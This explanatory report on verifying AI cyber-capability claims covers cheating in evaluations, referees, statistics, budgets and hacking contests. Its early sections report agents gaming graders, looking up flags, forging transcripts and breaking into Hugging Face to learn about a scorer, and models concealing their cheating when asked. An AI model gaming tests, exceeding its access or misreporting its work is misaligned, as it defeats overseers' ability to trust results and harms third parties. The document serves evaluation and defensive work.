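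Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting the report. They stand by their conclusions.

The investigation changed one part of the earlier account, the agents' motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many of them already believed that their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, which was reasonable given that the agents had taken files from a related benchmark, among other things. Hugging Face's records could show which files an agent opened but were a poor guide to why it wanted them. The models' reasoning is better evidence of motive, though it isn't proof.

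### Getting the flag without doing the task

An agent cheats if it obtains the flag without doing what the flag is supposed to prove. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it. Their employer, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating.

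Agents have cheated on these tests in two ways. In solution contamination, the agent looks up the answer. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, some agents searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, some agents crashed the target with a flood of requests or similar methods instead of exploiting the flaw. Crashing a server is an attack, but a much cruder one than the task was designed to measure.

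Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs, and the tool may have missed some cases. A referee who reads only a few transcripts could miss cheating this rare. If 4.8% of transcripts contain a successful cheat, a random sample of 20 has a 37% chance of containing none. At 0.3%, the referee would need to read about 1,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to review transcripts. Hamin and Edelman also advise closing loopholes in the task and stating clearly what the agent may not do.

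Outsiders can't rely on AI agents to report their own cheating. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. CyberScoop lists the five models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so the problem affects more than one developer.

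### ExploitGym's precautions

*ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. Jingxuan He, one of its authors, told Bloomberg that the team assumed models would look for shortcuts and built a mechanism to detect them. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that he had seen models cheat on the benchmark before, but only within the test environment and the files they had been given.

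OpenAI's agents concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce a valid one for any of their tasks. They did not submit these flags because they expected the scorer to reject them. Instead, they tried to forge more convincing transcripts and eventually attacked Hugging Face to get information about the scorer.

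As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never enabled this kind of check, so an agent could have submitted a calculated flag and received full marks. A benchmark may include checks that weren't used for a particular result, so whoever publishes the result should list the ones that ran.

The episode also suggests that organisers should generate flags at random instead of calculating them from a formula that an agent can discover. Unsolvable tasks were also part of the problem, because the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. It is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable, so a benchmark built from hundreds of real flaws will probably always contain some impossible tasks.

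### Three scores for one model

Cheating can make a model's score almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

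| How METR scores the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

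A simple attack test has the same problem. Suppose an agent captures the flag properly in four runs out of ten, cheats to get it in three and fails in the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% if the organisers exclude them. The organisers should decide before the test which rate they will use to judge the claim, and publish all three counts.

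Counting cheats as failures is usually the best choice, because an agent that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. This may underestimate the agent, which might have done the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. If there were many cheats, the organisers should close the loophole and run the test again without otherwise changing the instructions, since METR thinks that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

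Cheating can also be evidence of attack capability. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face to learn about its scorer has failed its assigned task but shown that it can attack a real company. A criminal would not care whether the agent had used the intended flaw. The fair way to report the break-in is as a failure at the original task and as separate evidence about attacks on live systems. Adding it to the success rate would be misleading.

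### Checking the result independently

In a small field, it may be impossible to find a referee with no ties to either side, so the referee should at least disclose any ties. The referee also needs raw logs sent directly from the sensors, not a selection made by one party.

Rerunning the attack on a clean copy of the target, as AgentCTF's format allowed, is one of the most useful checks. The referee rebuilds the target with a new flag, starts the same model in the same harness and keeps the builders away. If the agent succeeds again, hidden human help and leaked flags become much less likely explanations. The referee can then add a target of similar difficulty that the builders don't know about, to check whether somebody has written the solution into the harness.

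A failed rerun is harder to interpret than a successful one. An agent that succeeds three times in ten will fail three reruns in a row about a third of the time. The referee should report the failures without accusing anyone of fraud, and look for other signs, such as commands that the original transcript doesn't explain.

The referee also has to confirm which model ran. A harness can display "GPT-6 Astra" while sending its requests to a different model. If the referee owns the account and every request passes through the referee's machine, the operator can't switch models this way. The provider still could, so it should confirm in writing which version handled the requests. For an open model, the referee can compare a hash of the model's files with the hash of the published version.

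These checks are possible only while the model is available. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and withdrawn access even from its own researchers. That was a sensible response to a dangerous incident, but it prevented outsiders from repeating what the model had done. Before a public test, the developer should promise to keep the exact version being tested available to the referee until the checks are finished.

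### Who should do the checking?

The people with the best access to the evidence tend to be the least independent.

| Who checks | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Low, because it gains or loses from the result | Complete, including usage records and the model's reasoning |
| A paid evaluator | Moderate, because it wants to keep its client | Whatever the client provides, often in confidence |
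| A government institute | High commercially, though governments have interests too | Often good access to models, but seldom to all of a developer's internal records |
| A contest jury | High, if its members have no ties to the entrants | Complete for the target and the demonstration, poor for what happened beforehand |

A developer's own report can still be valuable. OpenAI disclosed in its report that its staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop it. A company that only wanted to look good would probably have left that out. But readers can't tell what a developer has omitted, so its report is most convincing where it is unflattering or where somebody else holds matching records.

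METR doesn't fit neatly into the table because it takes no payment but depends on the developer's permission. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says this approval process didn't change its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

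A government institute is not independent when it investigates itself, even though it has no product to sell. AISI voluntarily published a detailed report on its own agents' misconduct in July, but that report has the same weakness as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach.

For a public challenge, it is probably best to divide the work. A jury can control the target and collect its logs, the developer can supply the usage records, and an evaluator that both sides accept can read the transcripts. An agreement should allow the evaluator to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval, but give both sides a short period to point out factual errors or dangerous details.

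### What to publish, and when

The organisers can publish some details immediately without helping an attacker, including the rules, the model's version, the number of runs, the successes, failures and cheats, the amount of human help, and the hashes of the logs.

Testers should wait until a flaw is repaired before publishing its details. In its first account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said only that its models had exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software and that it had reported the flaw to the maker. A week later, it identified the product as Artifactory. By then, Willison notes, the maker had confirmed this and published release notes listing eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Even after a repair is released, it is worth giving users time to install it before publishing a working exploit.

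Hugging Face published its technical timeline about two weeks after the attack, by which time it had closed the original way in. Willison thought the timeline was detailed enough to serve as a crash course in modern adversarial security. Such a document can teach attackers as well as defenders, but publishing it was probably still right because other companies run similar systems and needed to know what to look for.

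Some material should go only to the referee, such as live passwords, customers' data, exploits that would work against systems nobody can repair quickly, and the names of victims who have not agreed to publicity. Delangue's request for complete traces is hard to grant in full because the agents had collected credentials belonging to Hugging Face and others, and a complete trace would contain them. A version with the secrets removed would serve most researchers almost as well.

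Developers may also want to withhold material to protect commercial secrets, and this reason is easier to abuse. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty word for word. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also state at the beginning of their report that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A referee should make a similar statement whenever a party has removed something, so that readers can tell whether the gaps matter.

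Hashes can make a log with withheld entries easier to trust. If the organisers publish a separate hash of each entry, they can release the harmless entries and withhold the rest. Anyone can then check the released entries against their hashes and count the missing ones. The organisers need to add random characters to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could discover a short secret, such as a weak password, by hashing guesses until one matched.

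The referee needs a safe place to read the evidence and a model whose safeguards won't block the analysis. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI's filters also interfered with Wijk and colleagues' work until OpenAI switched them off. A referee should arrange the workspace and the model before the test begins, since a commercial model's provider may take days to approve an exception.

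## How many targets and attempts does a claim need?

One verified success is enough to show that an AI system can carry out an attack. It takes dozens of attempts to show that the AI succeeds reliably, and many different targets to show that it can attack a particular kind of target.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "It can do this at least once" | One verified success, reported with the number of attempts |
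| "It does this reliably" | Dozens of attempts on fresh copies of the same target |
| "It can attack systems of this kind" | Many different targets that represent the kind, with a few attempts on each |

### When one success is enough

A verified success proves that the attack is possible, however many failures came before it. The number of failures still matters to anyone deciding how much to worry. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

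P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the chance of a single failure raised to the power of the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time therefore has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. Such an agent would be useful to a criminal who could keep trying unnoticed.

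But attempts are often not independent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of Astra on each of 50 ordinary computer tasks. Astra got full marks on 42 tasks every time, on two tasks four times, and on six tasks never, for an average of 87%. If every attempt had an independent 87% chance of success, Astra would fail a given task all five times in only about one in 29,000 cases. More attempts at those six tasks would probably have failed too. Similarly, an agent that succeeds on 5% of targets may be able to beat one target in twenty every time and the rest never, in which case 60 attempts on one target provide hardly more evidence than one.

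### What ten attempts can show

If an agent fails all ten of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, the success rate p at which ten failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening, and it comes from solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05. For a larger number of attempts n, the bound is close to 3/n. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate of an agent that succeeds every time.

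| Attempts | If all failed, the true rate could be as high as | If all succeeded, it could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

Hacktron ran each of its five models once, so each failure is compatible with almost any success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are much better evidence, but they only support a success rate of at least about 78%. A claim of 95% reliability on one target would need 59 successes in 59 runs.

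For results in between, statisticians use an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. For three successes in ten attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true success rate of 7% would get three or more successes about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from 26% to 88%.

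Many published error bars use a simpler method based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this method usually makes small tests look too precise. After ten failures in ten attempts, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the agent can never succeed. They find the exact interval too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that gives 11% to 60% for three successes in ten. The exact interval may still be better for a public dispute, because its caution makes it hard to accuse the organisers of overstating their evidence.

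Testers can estimate both possibility and reliability from the same runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives formulas for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. Among all possible groups of *k* observed runs, the share with at least one success estimates the first chance, and the share with only successes estimates the second.

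| Result | At least one success in three attempts | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 71% | 1% |
| 6 of 10 | 97% | 17% |

These estimates are rough because they come from ten runs. Systems can also improve on one measure but not the other. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of a model on simulated business tasks. Further training had clearly raised the model's success on a single attempt, but with 20 attempts, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks.

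The parties should choose the pass mark with the same care. The hypothetical wallet test described earlier required at least three successes in ten runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would pass about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would fail about 38% of the time. If the parties want a pass to be good evidence that the true rate exceeds 30%, they should require at least six successes in ten. They should also name the main starting position and harness beforehand, because the test includes six combinations of starting position and harness. An agent with only a 10% success rate in all six would get at least three successes in one or more of them about 35% of the time.

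### Telling two systems apart

The two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three and six of ten attempts, respectively. Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the second version is better, even though it succeeded twice as often. If the two were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37), according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%.

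Even so, the newer version was probably better. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is very cautious with small samples, and recommend a Bayesian calculation. If every success rate is assumed to be equally likely for each version at the start, the results of ten runs of each give about a 90% chance that the newer version is better. It also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had not. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60% with the usual test, evaluators would need 40 to 50 runs of each version.

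Smaller differences between agents need much more testing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that, with a typical amount of noise, testers need about nine runs of a whole benchmark per agent to detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 to detect one point. A ten-point difference might show up with one run per agent.

Testers can save some of this effort by giving both systems the same targets and comparing the results target by target. A target that is hard for one system is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that pairing two models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third if the scores have a correlation of 0.5.

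### One target attacked a hundred times

A hundred runs on one server can measure an agent's success rate on that server precisely, but they provide almost no evidence about how it would do on other servers. The agent may have succeeded because this server had an unusual mistake, which would help it in every run.

If testers choose *M* targets at random and run the agent *N* times on each, the variance of the average success rate is

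(differences between targets + run-to-run noise / N) / M

Adding targets reduces both terms, whereas adding runs per target reduces only the noise. The table shows results for 100 total runs, assuming, as Miller's worked example does, that the true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The standard error is roughly the typical gap between the measured average and the true average for all targets of that kind.

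| Targets | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 29 percentage points |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 |

A hundred targets with one run each give the most precise average, but testers can't tell whether a failed run means the target is impossible or the agent was unlucky. Repeating each target a few times helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a model "reaches" a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five runs. An agent with a 5% success rate would do that only about 2% of the time, so the rule removes most flukes, but it would also remove most of the rare successes that matter for the claim "it can do this at least once".

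Good targets are expensive, and further runs on an existing target are usually cheap, so organisers will be tempted to add runs to get a more precise result. But they shouldn't treat every run as separate evidence. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but pooling all 400 runs gave 2.5, about a third of that. When every target has the same number of runs, the correct method is to calculate the success rate on each target, average those rates, and base the standard error on how much they differ from one another. AISI estimates the error in its cyber results by resampling: it repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from those it used, then a new set of runs for each task, and checks how much the result changes.

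Targets can also be related to one another. Ten servers built from the same template may share the same weakness. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with school mathematics problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next, compared with 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. Survey statisticians describe the loss of precision with a design effect:

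1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of problems from each source, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike problems from the same source are. When ρ is zero the problems are effectively unrelated, and when it is one a second problem from the same source adds no information. The mathematics templates had a ρ of about 0.74, so ten problems from each gave a design effect of 7.7, and the 100 problems provided about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The effect can be much smaller. When Qiu grouped real programming tasks by the project they came from, ρ was only about 0.04.

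Nobody can estimate this effect from a single source. When Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from one project, resampling by project produced intervals that should have contained the right answer 95% of the time but never did. All 41 flaws that ExploitBench tests come from V8, so it can support a claim about V8 but not about browsers or software in general. The wallet test has the same limit, since all 60 runs attack one custody system.

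With only a few groups, even the usual corrections for grouped data tend to give intervals that are too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals. No statistical method can correct for a badly chosen set of targets. If organisers choose only systems they expect the agent to breach, even a hundred successes will give an inflated estimate of what it can do elsewhere.

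### Failures hold only up to the budget tried

An agent that fails with a million tokens may succeed with fifty million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes experiments in which AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

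AISI later tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs of each task, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete 80% of cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

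Low token limits are especially misleading for long attacks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work, though individual tasks vary a lot. No model it tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A hundred runs of one million tokens each would therefore probably all have failed, even though they would have used 100 million tokens in total. In the formula for repeated attempts, *p* is zero if each attempt is too short to succeed, so adding more attempts doesn't help.

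But a bigger budget doesn't help every agent. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a system called Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but raising its budget hardly improved its results, so it may have been using its tokens unproductively. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of a complete attack. Results that stay flat as the budget grows are much better evidence of inability than a single failure, though a better harness might still change them.

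Organisers can draw such a curve without repeating the test at every budget. They run the agent with a generous limit, record when each attempt succeeds, and calculate how many attempts would have succeeded under each lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this in dollars for Cybench and finds that success climbs steadily with spending. One weakness is that an agent may plan differently if it knows it has $5 rather than $500.

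The curve can also show the cheapest way to attack. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI and Irregular's tests, this cost fell as the budget grew, then rose because hopeless runs went on for longer. The measure can't be calculated without at least one success. After ten failures at $10 each, the true cost per success could be as low as $39, if the success rate is 26%, or the attack may not work at any price.

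### Equal budgets favour different systems

Money, tokens and hours can each serve as the common limit, and each produces a different winner.

| Equal amount of | Tends to favour | Suits a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cheap models, which can make more attempts | What an attacker could afford |
| Tokens | Models that do more with each token, even if each token costs more | How well models use a given amount of work |
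| Hours | Fast models, and systems that run many copies at once | Whether an attack would finish before defenders react |

By AISI's estimates, one full run of Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones costs as much as 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. If DeepSeek had a 5% chance of success per run, 71 independent runs would give it a 97% chance of at least one success. An equal-token test would give both models the same number of runs and might record DeepSeek as a failure. But if DeepSeek can't complete the attack at all within its token limit, extra runs wouldn't help.

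Tokens aren't a perfectly equal unit either, because developers divide text into tokens differently. A limit in hours needs a rule about how many copies of an agent can run at once, since an hour of work by fifty agents is quite different from an hour of work by one.

### The best of a hundred entrants

An open contest shows the best result that any entrant achieved, which may be far above what a typical entrant can do. If 100 entrants each have a 3% chance of breaking a target, and their attempts are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The headline will then be that AI broke the target, even though a typical entrant would probably fail.

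Selection also inflates the winner's score. Suppose 100 equally good agents each attack ten targets, with a 30% chance of success on each. The most likely winning score is seven out of ten, so someone reading only the winner's result would think its success rate was more than double the true figure. Running the winner again on new targets, like AgentCTF's hidden tasks, would correct this.

The winner's result is still useful to a defender, because attackers can copy the best method once they know it. But it is a poor guide for a company that wants to know how well an ordinary customer would do with the same model. Organisers can serve both by publishing every entrant's score and the number who registered but never submitted anything. Even the median entrant isn't typical of everyone with access to the model, since people who expect to do badly tend not to enter.

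Unequal numbers of teams can also distort a contest between people and AI systems. If 400 human teams and 20 AI teams enter, the humans have 400 chances to produce an unusually good or lucky team, and the AI systems have 20. The organisers could compare the median scores, or repeatedly draw 20 human teams at random and see how often the best of them beats the best AI team.

### What a fair comparison with people requires

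A claim such as "better than a human hacker" needs a defined comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That makes sense for general reasoning, but nearly all of those adults would fail to break into a company network, so an AI system could beat them without being much of a threat. For attack tests, the comparison group should usually be professionals who have experience with the kind of target being tested.

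It is hard to recruit enough people for a human comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists common faults in these comparisons, including small groups chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and machines, and no estimate of uncertainty. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, testers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's. Organisers of attack tests could report the same details.

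*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared how well ten professionals and seven AI systems found flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, beat nine of the ten professionals. Even if those ten were a random sample of the profession, the exact 95% interval for the share of professionals that ARTEMIS would beat runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The result also comes from a single network, and ARTEMIS was the best of the seven AI systems. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but hourly rates don't measure the cost per flaw found.

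People and agents should have the same starting information, permitted actions and definition of success, but giving them identical tools may not be fair. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces, so a test that required clicking through menus would partly measure that weakness instead of its ability to attack. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) describes this as the difference between performance and competence, since the way a test is given can hide an ability. Each side should therefore have tools that suit it. The organisers should list these tools and must also decide whether the people may use AI. If people may use it, the test compares an agent working alone with a person working with AI, which is probably closer to real security work.

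It is difficult to give an agent and a person equal time because the agent can work through the night and the person can't. Giving both 20 working hours compares their skill, while giving both two days compares what they could do to a real target before anyone noticed. If the agent may run as ten copies, it would be fair to compare it with a team as well as with one person.

Human participants also need a reason to try hard. A volunteer who stops after two hours shows little about the limits of human skill, just as a run with a tiny token budget shows little about what an agent can do. Organisers should pay professionals a normal rate, add a reward for success and record how long each person worked.

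## What have organised contests found?

The winner of the first all-machine hacking contest finished last against 14 human teams in 2016. In November 2025, the best AI team in a much larger contest solved 32 of 36 challenges, while the best human team solved them all. By spring 2026, the top fifty teams in a big student contest all had perfect scores, and the organisers could not measure how much of that was due to AI. These results suggest rapid progress, but the contests' entrants, targets and rules differed too much to establish a trend.

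### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, created the Cyber Grand Challenge to test whether computers could attack and repair software by themselves. More than 100 American groups registered, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The machines had no network connection to the outside world (an air gap), so nobody could help them during the game.

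The machines did not use language models. Mayhem, the eventual winner, found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs until it fails. It found the rest by symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would reach a given part of a program.

Across 96 rounds, the organisers released 82 programs that the machines had never seen. Each machine had to find flaws in them, write attacks on its rivals' copies and repair its own. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the people who wrote each program had to supply an input that triggered its planted flaw, so every target had a reference solution. To score, an attack had to leave chosen values in two of the processor's registers or read four bytes from a specified area of memory; crashing the program was not enough. The scoring system settled these details only when the attack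 ran, so a machine couldn't pass by repeating a prepared answer.

DARPA (2016) treated the first results as provisional, audited them overnight and confirmed third place only on 7 August. The public archive holds every attack and repair the machines deployed, with a trace of how each successful attack worked.

This record let an outsider examine an odd result. In *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll (2016) points out that Mayhem won even though delays in receiving data left it doing nothing for about the last 30 rounds. The scoring rules may help to explain this. Replacing a program took it offline for a round, and a repair that slowed the program down also lost points. A machine that left its programs alone avoided both penalties. Winning therefore depended partly on knowing when not to repair a program, so a high score was not a pure measure of skill at attacking.

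### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem played against some of the world's best human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the annual hacker conference. *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), published by the contest's organisers, LegitBS, lists Mayhem last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, just behind a team with 73,368. The winners, PPP, had 113,555. Mayhem overtook human teams many times during the game, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days.

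LegitBS had told some teams that the scoring system would keep re-running their attacks in later rounds, but the system did not. LegitBS was able to re-run the game afterwards and correct the scores because it had kept more than the final scoreboard. It said it would release the data from both versions.

The human contest favoured the machine, Mayhem, in one respect, because LegitBS had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format and its simplified operating system, on which programs couldn't open a file. Mayhem finished less than 2% behind the nearest human team, but the gap would probably have been wider on ordinary software. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, had called the human contest the masters' home turf.

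Brumley ran the company behind Mayhem and mentored PPP, so he had a stake in both sides. He says PPP's members suspected one line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem did so in a fraction of a second. People were better at inventing new kinds of attack, which Mayhem could not look for unless somebody had programmed it to.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next such contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source software. This time the systems could use language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a final in August 2025 that lasted about 143 hours and included seven of the original 42 teams. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credit for using models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, says the rules prohibited human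 interaction. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, adds that the systems had no internet access except to approved AI models and the resources needed to build them.

The contest only partly tested the ability to attack. A system earned at most two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for repairing it. An input that crashed the program was enough proof, which is well short of taking control of the program, so the standard for an attack was lower than in 2016. However, the targets were real programs of up to 4.9 million lines, including the network analysis tool Wireshark.

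DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and repaired 25%. These figures combine the results of all the teams, so any single system may not have found close to 54.

DARPA originally said that the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected this to 63, which raised the success rate from 77% to 86% although the number found did not change. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These are perhaps the best evidence of ability, because the organisers could have accidentally made the planted flaws easier to find than real ones.

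Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for the security firm Theori. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability rather than to better technology. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then largely stopped scoring. The Wireshark project, which needed about a terabyte of disk space, probably triggered this. Several of the analysts had helped build the winning system, so they had no obvious reason to credit its lead to rivals' crashes.

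The overall ranking is also a poor guide to which system was the best attacker. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving flaws, 70.1 points to Atlanta's 79.6, but came sixth overall because it lost most of its points for repairs to a bug in its submission software. The exact causes of the crashes remain uncertain, partly because the teams chose which of their systems' records to send to the organisers. The contest had three unscored practice rounds, but these did not prepare every system for the scale of the final.

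### Palisade's case for open prizes

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by improving its harness or instructions. Evaluators mostly do this in-house. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) argue that a single evaluator can easily miss what a model can do, and that prizes open to everyone are a cheap remedy. They work for Palisade Research, which studies AI risks.

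In two cases, a later team scored much higher than the first test had. In a test by Meta, models succeeded at only 5% of tasks that involved overflowing a program's memory. Google's Project Zero team reached 100% by making fairly simple changes to the harness. On another popular set of tasks, an early study reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o, and Palisade raised this to 92% in five weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that outside groups have reportedly found more cyber ability in some models than pre-release tests did.

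Palisade tried out open prizes in March 2025 by holding AI tracks at two contests with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training.

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 20 | 62 |
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one challenge | 158 | 3,994 |
| Challenges solved by the best AI agent | 19 | 20 |
| Its rank | 20th | 859th |
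| Its position among registered teams | Top 5% | Top 11% |
| Its position among teams that solved something | Top 13% | Top 22% |

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of denominator, because more than half the registered teams in each contest solved nothing. Beating a team that registered but did not take part shows little skill.

Cyber Apocalypse provides the better evidence for Petrov and Volkov's argument. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two of the 62 challenges, while CAI, an agent built by a start-up, solved 20. If Palisade had been the only evaluator, it would have reported that AI could solve 8% of the challenges when the true figure was at least 32%. Palisade's agents solved fewer because about two thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its harness for that.

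AI vs. Humans offers some support too. Palisade tried to choose challenges so that AI would solve about half, judging by one of its own agents, but four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19 out of 20. But the contest was too easy to distinguish good harnesses from adequate ones. CAI's builders spent about 500 hours on their harness and another entrant spent 17, yet both agents solved 19 challenges. So did a version of the coding tool Claude Code that Palisade had only prompted to play.

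The evidence for using a crowd is weaker than it looks. Only two AI teams entered Cyber Apocalypse, and one of them was Palisade, so a single outside team accounts for the whole improvement. For the AI vs. Humans contest, Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for attacking systems. None accepted, although CAI's team volunteered. The $7,500 prize fund was probably too small to attract companies on its own. Even if CAI's builders had won all of it, they would have earned only $15 an hour for their work.

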